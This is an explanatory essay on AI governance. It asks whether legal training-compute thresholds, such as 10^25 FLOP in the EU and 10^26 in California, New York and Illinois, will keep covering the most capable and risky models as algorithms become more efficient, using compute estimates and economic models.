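# Whether frontier AI risk will keep tracking the largest training runs

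## What is a training-compute threshold for?

A training-compute threshold is a legal rule that singles out AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers whose models exceed the threshold take on extra duties, such as assessing whether the model could help someone build a weapon or reporting serious incidents to a government office. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such a rule. The earliest was a US federal rule. President Biden introduced it in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on entering office, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology.

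A training-compute threshold is based on the observation that models have become more capable as developers have used more computation to train them. More capable models can do more harm. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so critics expect dangerous models to appear below the threshold. Supporters of thresholds reply that the developers with the most computing power use those methods too, so the most capable systems, and the newest dangers, still come from the largest training runs.

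### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A language model consists of a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the computer runs text through the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual token and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store numbers with a decimal point. One such operation is called a FLOP. The EU's legal definition, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, is slightly broader and covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers".

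Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, while a chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, a common chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week when running at 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, ten thousand A100s would take about a year to perform 10^26 operations. A real training run would take longer, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

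Outsiders can estimate the total for a language model from two numbers that some developers publish:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two, because the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum. Working back from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. N counts only active parameters because some models, known as mixtures of experts, send each token through only some of their parameters, and the idle ones add almost no computation.

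DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a mixture of experts. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion:

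6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek and Meta used almost the same amount of training text, but Llama 3.1 405B took more than eleven times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 used a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and Llama used nearly four times the threshold. Putting DeepSeek-V3's full 671 billion parameters into the formula by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

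The formula covers only the main training run, called pretraining. Developers then train the model on selected examples (fine-tuning) and by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). Heim and Koessler, who support thresholds, would leave this later work out of the count. In the cases they knew of, fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pretraining compute and at most about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. Many firms also fine-tune the same base model repeatedly, and each would have to recalculate the total. But Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. On those figures, the later work may greatly improve the model's abilities while adding little to the compute total. The percentages date from 2024, before developers put large amounts of compute into reinforcement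 learning, so the case for counting it is stronger now.

### The lines in law

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, in the July 2026 consolidation on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, sets out when a general-purpose model counts as one "with systemic risk". A model can qualify by having "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that any model with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute has them. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A recital that Heim and Koessler quote includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the compute total.

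Crossing 10^25 creates a presumption that the provider can contest. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the provider must base its argument on what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models above it.

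California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data and many possible uses) that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The total includes the compute the developer uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

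SB 53 also distinguishes developers by revenue. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report when releasing it. Heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the statute ties to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition of a frontier model gives officials no discretion to include a model below the compute threshold or exempt one above it. In November 2026 the state announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026),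 so more requirements may follow.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which the legislature rewrote in 2026, now has California's compute threshold, counting rule and revenue test almost word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, has them too, and adds yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's definition excludes companies that only use, host or build on other people's models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). No federal threshold is in force, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026)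 describes the three state laws as in essence a national framework.

An earlier version of the New York State Senate bill also covered any model that a developer made by distilling a frontier model, that is, by training a new model on the stronger one's outputs. The law could have applied to such a model even if training it took very little compute. The current definition has no such clause.

### Misses and false alarms

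These laws use the threshold as an easy first test to decide which models get a closer look. None of them treats a high count as proof of danger. Heim and Koessler want the threshold to alert regulators to potentially risky models and to make companies put proper resources into understanding what those models can do. They think the precautions a model finally needs should depend on evaluations of the model itself. SB 53 fits this pattern fairly well. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a way of generating evidence about risk, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check.

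A compute threshold misses a model when the model is dangerous but falls below the threshold, so nobody is required to examine it. A false alarm is a harmless model above the threshold, whose developer has to do unnecessary paperwork. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP selects Llama 3.1 405B for closer examination but not DeepSeek-V3. A threshold of 10^26 selects neither, and 10^24 selects both, along with many less capable models.

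A false alarm requires a developer to run some evaluations and write a report, while a miss could end in the kind of catastrophe the laws are meant to prevent. That difference favors a low threshold, but a very low one would cover universities and small firms and give the regulator more reports than it could handle. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, the highest level of general capability that any model has reached. In the same findings, it conceded that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

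The EU can correct misses by designating models below its threshold, and providers can challenge false alarms. California's revenue test reduces the burden of false alarms on small developers but doesn't address misses. It also creates a gap, since a start-up with a dangerous model above 10^26 operations doesn't need a risk framework until its revenue exceeds the limit.

Developers have to budget for compute in advance, so a compute threshold can be applied before a model is finished. A direct test of danger would be a better filter if it could run in time, but evaluators need a model to test, and nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release. By then the developer may have used it internally for months, or may have published its parameters, which nobody can recall. Pinsent Masons report that the recitals of the AI Act rely on this advance planning. Training takes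 so much of it that a provider should know before development ends whether the model will cross the threshold. In California a company becomes a frontier developer once it has begun a training run that it intends to take past 10^26.

The same preference is reflected in the criteria for reviewing SB 53's definitions. California's Department of Technology must carry out this review by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. When it recommends changes, it must consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on all three. The calculation is short, and a company that rents out chips can confirm how much a customer used without exposing the customer's secrets. Compute also tracks cost, which keeps most small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game, because a developer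 who cuts it without changing its training method will generally end up with a weaker model. They grant that better methods loosen this connection, but they expect the change to be gradual.

### What a defender of thresholds might be claiming

People who say that thresholds still work can mean different things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

The ranking claim is that at any time the most capable models are those trained with the most compute. One could test it by ranking the models available on a given date by capability and by training compute, then checking whether the same models top both lists, without assessing how dangerous any of them are.

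The first-arrival claim is that a dangerous capability appears first in the models trained with the most compute. If that is true, a threshold could give early warning, because governments would see each new danger first in a handful of models from rich developers and have some time to build defences before cheaper models could do the same. The first-arrival claim could be false even if the ranking claim is true. The largest model could be the most capable overall while a much smaller one, trained on specialised biological data, was the first to be of real use in designing a pathogen.

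The fixed-line claim is that a fixed FLOP threshold written into law will keep covering the models that pose the risk. It is the most demanding of the claims, and a simple calculation shows how it can be false even if the others are true.

Suppose that a danger level, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, first appears in the largest model of its day, which took 10^27 FLOP to train, and that no smaller run could have reached it then. The legal threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Suppose also that the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler report for the period since 2010, and that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every nine months, in line with an estimate in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. After about two and a half years, the compute needed to reach the danger level has fallen tenfold. The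 largest run now uses about 3 × 10^28 FLOP and still produces the most capable model in the world, so the ranking claim is true. The first-arrival claim is also true, because the danger first appeared in the largest model. But the fixed-line claim no longer holds, because a developer can reach the danger level with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP and so have no legal duty. Slower progress in algorithms would only delay this, as long as efficiency keeps improving and the threshold doesn't change.

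Legislators intended the threshold to be revised. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) presents 10^25 as an initial figure for capturing the most advanced models, and Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In California, the Department of Technology recommends changes and the legislature decides. It is harder to determine whether the threshold should rise or fall. SB 53's review clause calls for a definition that applies to models at the frontier, and a law with that aim should raise its threshold as the largest runs grow, in the example towards 3 × 10^28. A law that aims to catch every model at the danger level should instead lower its threshold below 10^26 and then halve it every nine months. Heim and Koessler list reasons for moving in each direction and conclude that the right one is not obvious.

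## Why might cheaper training raise the frontier?

Developers with the largest budgets can also use better algorithms, and defenders of compute thresholds base their argument on this. If that argument is right, cheaper training advances the frontier as well as spreading existing capabilities, and the newest risks keep appearing in the largest runs.

### The case for a crude filter

Heim and Koessler want compute to decide only which models get a closer look, and they argue that regulators should choose a measure that suits the duty it triggers. A crude but cheap measure can trigger duties that cost little and that a regulator can later lift, such as notifying an office or running evaluations. Expensive restrictions should wait for a better measure. Other fields already work this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they average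 45 million monthly users, although crossing that threshold does not itself make a platform dangerous.

More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen data. A lower loss usually comes with greater capabilities. These increase risk because they allow more harmful misuse and lead people to rely on the model more, so its failures can do more harm.

Training compute is only loosely related to a model's abilities, and those abilities are only loosely related to harm. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although performance on some of those tasks recovered in even larger models. Abilities can also appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. The harm from a given ability depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is therefore "a very crude proxy for risk".

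Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first test because the alternatives do worse. A company can pick favorable evaluations, or build a model that scores badly on the chosen benchmark but keeps the ability the benchmark is meant to detect. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms by multiplying training compute by their efficiency. But calculating it requires choosing a benchmark, testing the finished model and obtaining details that developers keep secret, so Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it for now.

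Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* focuses on the cost of the alternatives. If regulators relied on capability tests alone, every new model would have to be tested, including thousands that nobody has reason to fear, and many start-ups could not afford it. The article proposes setting the threshold just above the compute used to train GPT-4, which was then among the most capable models, and below that of the next generation. Developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities. If they found none, the government would raise the threshold and wait for the next generation.

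That procedure gives warning only if each new danger comes from a run larger than any before it. Better algorithms seem to threaten that condition, because they let a smaller run match the capabilities of a larger one.

### One improvement, two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, answer the worry with a simple model. (Lennart Heim also co-wrote the case for thresholds above.) A developer spends *i* dollars on training and gets *b* operations for the money. Training turns those operations into a model with performance *p*:

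b = h(i)

p = a(b)

Combining the two gives p = a(h(i)), where *h* describes how many operations a dollar buys and *a* describes how much performance current algorithms get from a given number of operations. Both improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

Better chips and algorithms raise the performance a developer can get at each level of spending. This produces both what Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, where a developer can reach a fixed level of performance for less money, and the performance effect, where a developer with a fixed budget can reach higher performance.

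They then follow three developers with constant budgets: a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual. "Capability X" appears in any model above a certain level of performance, which none of them can reach at the start. The large investor can reach it after one round of improvement, the company after two and the individual after three. By then the large investor has moved far beyond it and may have found other capabilities that the company and the individual cannot yet reach. Developers therefore acquire each capability in order of budget, largest first.

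This result follows almost directly from the set-up, because all three developers are on the same upward-sloping curve, so a bigger budget always buys a better model. The result depends on the assumptions that developers share their algorithms, that the largest spender keeps spending more than the rest, and that more compute continues to increase capability.

The model measures training runs in dollars, whereas legal thresholds use operations. Cheaper chips bring more developers within the scope of the law by letting them afford 10^26 FLOP, but they don't change what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can do. Only better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute than the threshold. Heim and Koessler suspect that the EU's legislators confused hardware efficiency with algorithmic efficiency, because Article 51 of the AI Act lists "increased hardware efficiency" beside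 algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend the threshold.

### A leader and a follower

Suppose a leader trains with 10^27 FLOP and a follower with 10^25. Both then adopt algorithms that are 100 times as efficient, and each trains a new model with as many FLOP as before.

| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Effective compute before the gain | Effective compute after the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
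| Leader | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^29 |
| Follower | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^27 |

Suppose a leader can train with 10^27 FLOP and a follower with 10^25, and better algorithms then cut the compute needed for a given performance 100-fold. The follower can now build what the leader could build before, but the leader now has the equivalent of 10^29 FLOP under the old algorithms and is still 100 times ahead. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given performance in language models falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a 100-fold gain takes a little over four years.

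To overtake, the follower needs better algorithms than the leader has. Write C for training compute and E for algorithmic efficiency, with L for the leader and F for the follower. The follower comes out ahead when

E_F × C_F > E_L × C_L

or, rearranged,

E_F / E_L > C_L / C_F

The right-hand side is 100 in this example, so the follower's efficiency advantage must exceed 100-fold. A gain that both developers adopt multiplies both sides of the first inequality equally, so it doesn't change who is ahead. If the follower alone discovers a 30-fold improvement, its effective compute rises to 3 × 10^26, still less than a third of the leader's. A 200-fold improvement would raise it to 2 × 10^27, twice the leader's. But the follower would stay ahead only until the leader learned the method and trained again, with an effective compute of 2 × 10^29.

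A smaller gap in compute is easier to overcome. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with more than eleven times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, but Epoch AI judges that DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat it, so the smaller run met the overtaking condition. However, DeepSeek trained its model later and could use newer methods. The case is evidence that a gap of about eleven times can close within months, but it is weaker evidence about a gap of 100 times between developers working at the same time.

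Developers can differ greatly in how efficiently they use training compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used data on 809 language models released between late 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, depended on training compute, release period and developer. They estimated that progress shared across the field raised compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5 over the period. They also estimated that the most efficient developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as a reference group of small developers.

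Overtaking depends on how efficient a developer is relative to the leader, rather than to small developers. Mertens and colleagues' coefficients imply that OpenAI was about 10 times as efficient as small developers. On those figures, the most efficient developers, at 61 times, were only about six times as efficient as OpenAI, far short of the 100-fold advantage our follower needs. The OpenAI estimate is very imprecise because it rests on few models.

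Efficiency varies more between individual models than between developers. After allowing for developer and date, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. If an efficient developer's best model were compared with the worst model of a leader that is efficient on average, the developer and model differences together could exceed 100-fold. GPT-4.5, the top scorer in the data, was less efficient than OpenAI's other models would suggest. Part of this variation must come from fine-tuning for particular tasks and from errors in the compute figures, some of which are guesses by outsiders. A follower therefore has some chance of overtaking a leader whose run goes badly, but would need a great deal of luck to do so repeatedly.

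Over the whole period, training compute for the top-ranked models grew about 5,000-fold, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to scale. The result holds without the models whose compute figures were guessed. They left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Including those models lowered the share they attributed to scale, though scale remained the largest factor. Their data end before most of today's reasoning models came out.

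Secrecy can also help the leader. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Large developers can hire more researchers, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) stresses that those researchers need chips for their experiments. If the leader finds most of the new methods and keeps them secret, the follower falls further behind than in the example. But a follower that can copy the leader's finished model, or learn from its outputs, does not have to pay the full cost of the leader's training.

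### Whether the leader spends the savings

The leader could also use a 100-fold efficiency gain to save money, by training its next model with 10^25 FLOP to match its old one. The follower would then catch up, and the frontier would not advance.

After DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, many commentators predicted that AI companies would buy fewer chips. Others, including Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, appealed to the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently. Epoch AI's essay on the dispute agrees that spending will probably rise but rejects the analogy, because most studies of energy markets find that higher efficiency reduces total use. Drivers with more economical cars, for example, mostly just spend less on fuel.

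According to Epoch AI, the effect of cheaper AI on spending depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods, which measures how readily buyers switch to AI when its price falls. If the elasticity is above one, a fall in price increases the share of income that goes to AI. For example, if the price of a unit of AI work halves and customers buy three times as much, spending rises by half, but if they buy only one and a half times as much, it falls by a quarter. Epoch AI expects spending to rise because AI could replace human labor, on which businesses spend far more than they do on computers. Better algorithms also make a very large training run more attractive, since the same outlay produces a more capable model.

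The historical evidence on whether cheaper computing raises spending is mixed. Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of a computation fell more than a trillionfold. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US GDP in 2000, then shrank relative to the economy even though chips kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests the market became saturated, since a person who owns one smartphone gets little from a second. In AI, by contrast, spending on compute has grown more than a thousandfold during the deep-learning era while algorithms improved rapidly.

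This growth shows that spending can rise while training becomes more efficient, but it doesn't establish that the efficiency gains caused the increase. Investors may have paid for larger runs because earlier models sold well, and they might have paid even more if algorithms had not improved. Total spending on compute also includes the chips that serve customers, so it can rise even if training runs don't get larger.

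*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that companies put everything they save through efficiency into building smarter models and are limited only by their finances. Amodei is in a position to know the companies' motives, but he also has an interest in persuading investors that the spending will pay off.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) observes that the largest developers can keep increasing their compute only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it. Revenue has grown fast enough so far. The leader can stay ahead without spending more if the follower's budget stays flat. But if the leader's training runs stayed at 10^27 FLOP while the follower's grew fourfold a year, the follower would catch up in a little over three years, even with no advantage in algorithms.

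### Methods that work best at scale

Some methods may be more useful to developers with more compute, although the two-developer example treats an improvement as equally useful to everyone. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) distinguishes compute-independent innovations, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help large models but do little for small ones or even harm them.

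Compute-equivalent gain measures the value of a method as the compute a model needs without it, divided by the compute an equally good model needs with it. A gain of 2 means the method halves the compute needed, and a gain below 1 means the method increases it. The gain for the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, can be calculated from figures in the 2017 paper that introduced it. The best earlier system for translating English into French had used 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, and a transformer did as well with 3.3 × 10^18, a gain of about 23. A comparison with a larger system gave a gain of about 50.

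Sanderson and colleagues also trained two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They added methods to a basic model and recorded how many training steps each variant took to reach the same loss. The table gives the compute-equivalent gains.

| Method | What it does | Class | Estimate from earlier papers | Test, 50 million parameters | Test, 110 million parameters |
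|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Relates all the tokens in a text to one another in parallel | Dependent | 20–50 | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Sends each token through part of the network | Dependent | 7–11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention | Relates each token to only some earlier ones | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Shares part of the calculation to save memory | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
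| Rotary embeddings | Encode the order of tokens | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization | Keeps values inside the network in a steady range | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Makes better use of the chip's memory | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Rotary embeddings, layer normalization and FlashAttention together | | Independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The largest gains in the literature come from compute-dependent methods. Josephson, who worked on the study, estimates that they account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. If future breakthroughs are similar, each will help the leader more than the follower.

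The experiments give this only weak support. Sparse attention and multi-query attention improved with size, as predicted, but only from worse than the basic model to about equal to it on this measure. The score for sparse attention is also hard to reconcile with the scoring method. At the larger size, it reached a lower loss than the basic model in the same number of steps, which should have given it a gain above 1. The combined benefit of the compute-independent methods, which were supposed to help equally at any size, fell by about half as the model grew. Both test models were thousands of times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

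Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes up to about 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, they estimate that the switch to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better division of compute between model size and training data reduced it by another factor of 3.7.

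Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, all the improvements together might yield only a 20-fold gain. They conclude that developers with large budgets gained far more from a decade of algorithmic progress than those with small budgets.

If a new method multiplies effective compute by 20 for the follower, training at 10^25 FLOP, and by 50 for the leader, training at 10^27, the follower's effective compute rises to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the leader's to 5 × 10^28. The gap between them widens from 100-fold to 250-fold.

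But the estimate of 352 extends measurements on tiny models across several orders of magnitude, and the study stops in 2023. Every serious developer already uses transformers, so the switch to them can't give today's leader a new advantage. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four later refinements to the transformer, the slope of the relationship between compute and loss barely changed, which means the refinements helped large and small models about equally. The leader's extra benefit depends on further discoveries that help larger models more, and these have been rare.

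Josephson also reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson. Few organizations can run experiments at frontier scale, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed, so researchers may be able to find compute-dependent methods in small experiments and extrapolate. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of advanced chips, more than most outsiders can get. That seems a fair answer for individuals and universities, but a well-funded follower could afford such experiments.

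The advantage of scale would matter less if capability stopped rising with compute. Pilz and colleagues give the example of handwritten digit recognition, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Once a leader is that close to perfect, further improvements mainly help others catch up. Fogelson and colleagues show that the gap between the leader and the others eventually closes on any performance measure that has a maximum.

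### How far the argument reaches

The ranking claim is that the most capable model at any time is the one trained with the most compute. It follows if developers share their algorithms, the leader keeps outspending the rest, and more compute still produces more capability. These assumptions don't have to hold exactly. Our follower can be ten times as efficient as the leader and remain well behind. The assumptions matter much more when several developers train with similar amounts of compute, because an ordinary difference in skill can then change the ranking.

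The claim that the largest training run will reach dangerous capabilities first assumes that those capabilities depend on general performance. Pilz and colleagues model a dangerous capability as appearing at a fixed level of performance, so the largest spender reaches it first. That is plausible for an ability such as hacking, which draws on many skills at once. They expect most dangerous capabilities to be like this, but they mention exceptions. The protein-structure program AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 used, and similar tools might help someone design a pathogen. They also warn that developers may overlook a dangerous capability in their own model, in which case the largest run could produce it first without anyone knowing.

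The argument does not support the fixed-line claim, and the access effect counts against it. In the two-developer example, the follower reaches the leader's old capabilities with a run of 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds neither California's threshold nor the EU's. The follower's model then poses any danger that the leader's old model did. By then the leader will have a much more capable model, which might help governments defend themselves but does not make the follower's model less dangerous.

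## Do the most capable models still use the most compute?

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker criticized company safety policies and early regulation for treating training compute as a measure of how much harm a model could do. She considered the relationship between compute and risk too unstable to regulate by. That dispute was difficult to settle with data because risk is hard to measure. The claim that the most capable models at any time are those trained with the most compute is easier to check, because it concerns only capability. Three models that OpenAI released in 2025 do not fit it.

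### GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, o3 in April and GPT-5 in August. GPT-4.5 probably took the most compute of the three, yet it was the least capable. On the AECI, GPT-4.5 scores 137 and o3 scores 149. The AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The two scores come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures that Anthropic published in December 2026. GPT-5 later set a new state of the art.

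Developers seldom publish training totals, so the compute side of the comparison depends on outside estimates. Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025. These are some of the entries:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
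| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
| o3 | No figure, probably above 10^25 | Speculative |

Epoch AI appears to have estimated GPT-4.5's training compute from the model's benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate can't be used to test whether the most capable models use the most compute, because the method assumes that capability follows compute.

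The chips are better evidence. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI put the GPT-4.5 run at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If the chips ran at a third of that speed on average, the low end comes to

40,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × (10^15 ÷ 3) ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP

and the high end to about 5 × 10^26. For o3 there is only a ceiling. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) names it among the models that took less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, which means less than about 6 × 10^25. On these figures GPT-4.5 took at least 1.6 times as much compute as o3, and possibly eight times as much or more.

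Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and attributes this to a change in what OpenAI did after pretraining. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything that followed. Around September 2024, they learned to use far more reinforcement learning effectively, which produced the reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, pretraining that would have cost $200 million now costs $20 million, while later training still costs $2 million. The tenfold figure is rough because the data are limited and the reduction differs between benchmarks.

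That explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI attributes this mostly to a lack of time. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments and carefully designed training tasks, and a larger model is slower and more expensive to train this way. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and regarded that as a disaster. So OpenAI pushed reinforcement learning as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

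The earlier comparison of a leader and a follower also applies to two models from the same company. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 because its gain in efficiency outweighed GPT-4.5's advantage in compute. This is a problem for the claim that the most capable models use the most compute, because OpenAI had full access to its own methods, so secrecy can't explain the result. A long gap between releases can't explain it either, at least for o3, which followed GPT-4.5 by less than two months. But the case may show only that developers try a new method on smaller models first. If so, the usual order should return once they can apply the method to their largest runs.

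### Whether GPT-6 restored the order

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that training compute would rise again, with GPT-6 needing much more than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could increase reinforcement-learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months, and any large increase after that would greatly raise total training compute. OpenAI was also about to bring many more chips online. Epoch AI acknowledged that a shortage of good data or training tasks could limit the total.

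The prediction probably held for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, but this is unconfirmed. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls the model the first from Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program. A company with many more chips usually trains larger models on them, but it could also use them to run more experiments or serve customers.

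Even with a compute total for GPT-6 Astra, the ranking claim would be hard to test for late 2026 because the leading models are so close. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164. If Fable 5.1 used more compute than GPT-6 Astra, the ranking claim would hold for software engineering but not for general capability. Epoch AI's list stops too early to help, since it omits GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 and every Grok model after Grok-3.

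Epoch AI has also projected from the trend that about 30 models would pass 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the three state laws, by the start of 2027. The first model in its data to do so was Grok-3, in February 2025. A statement from Anthropic is a reason to think the projection is too high.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took much less. These included some that had advanced the frontier.

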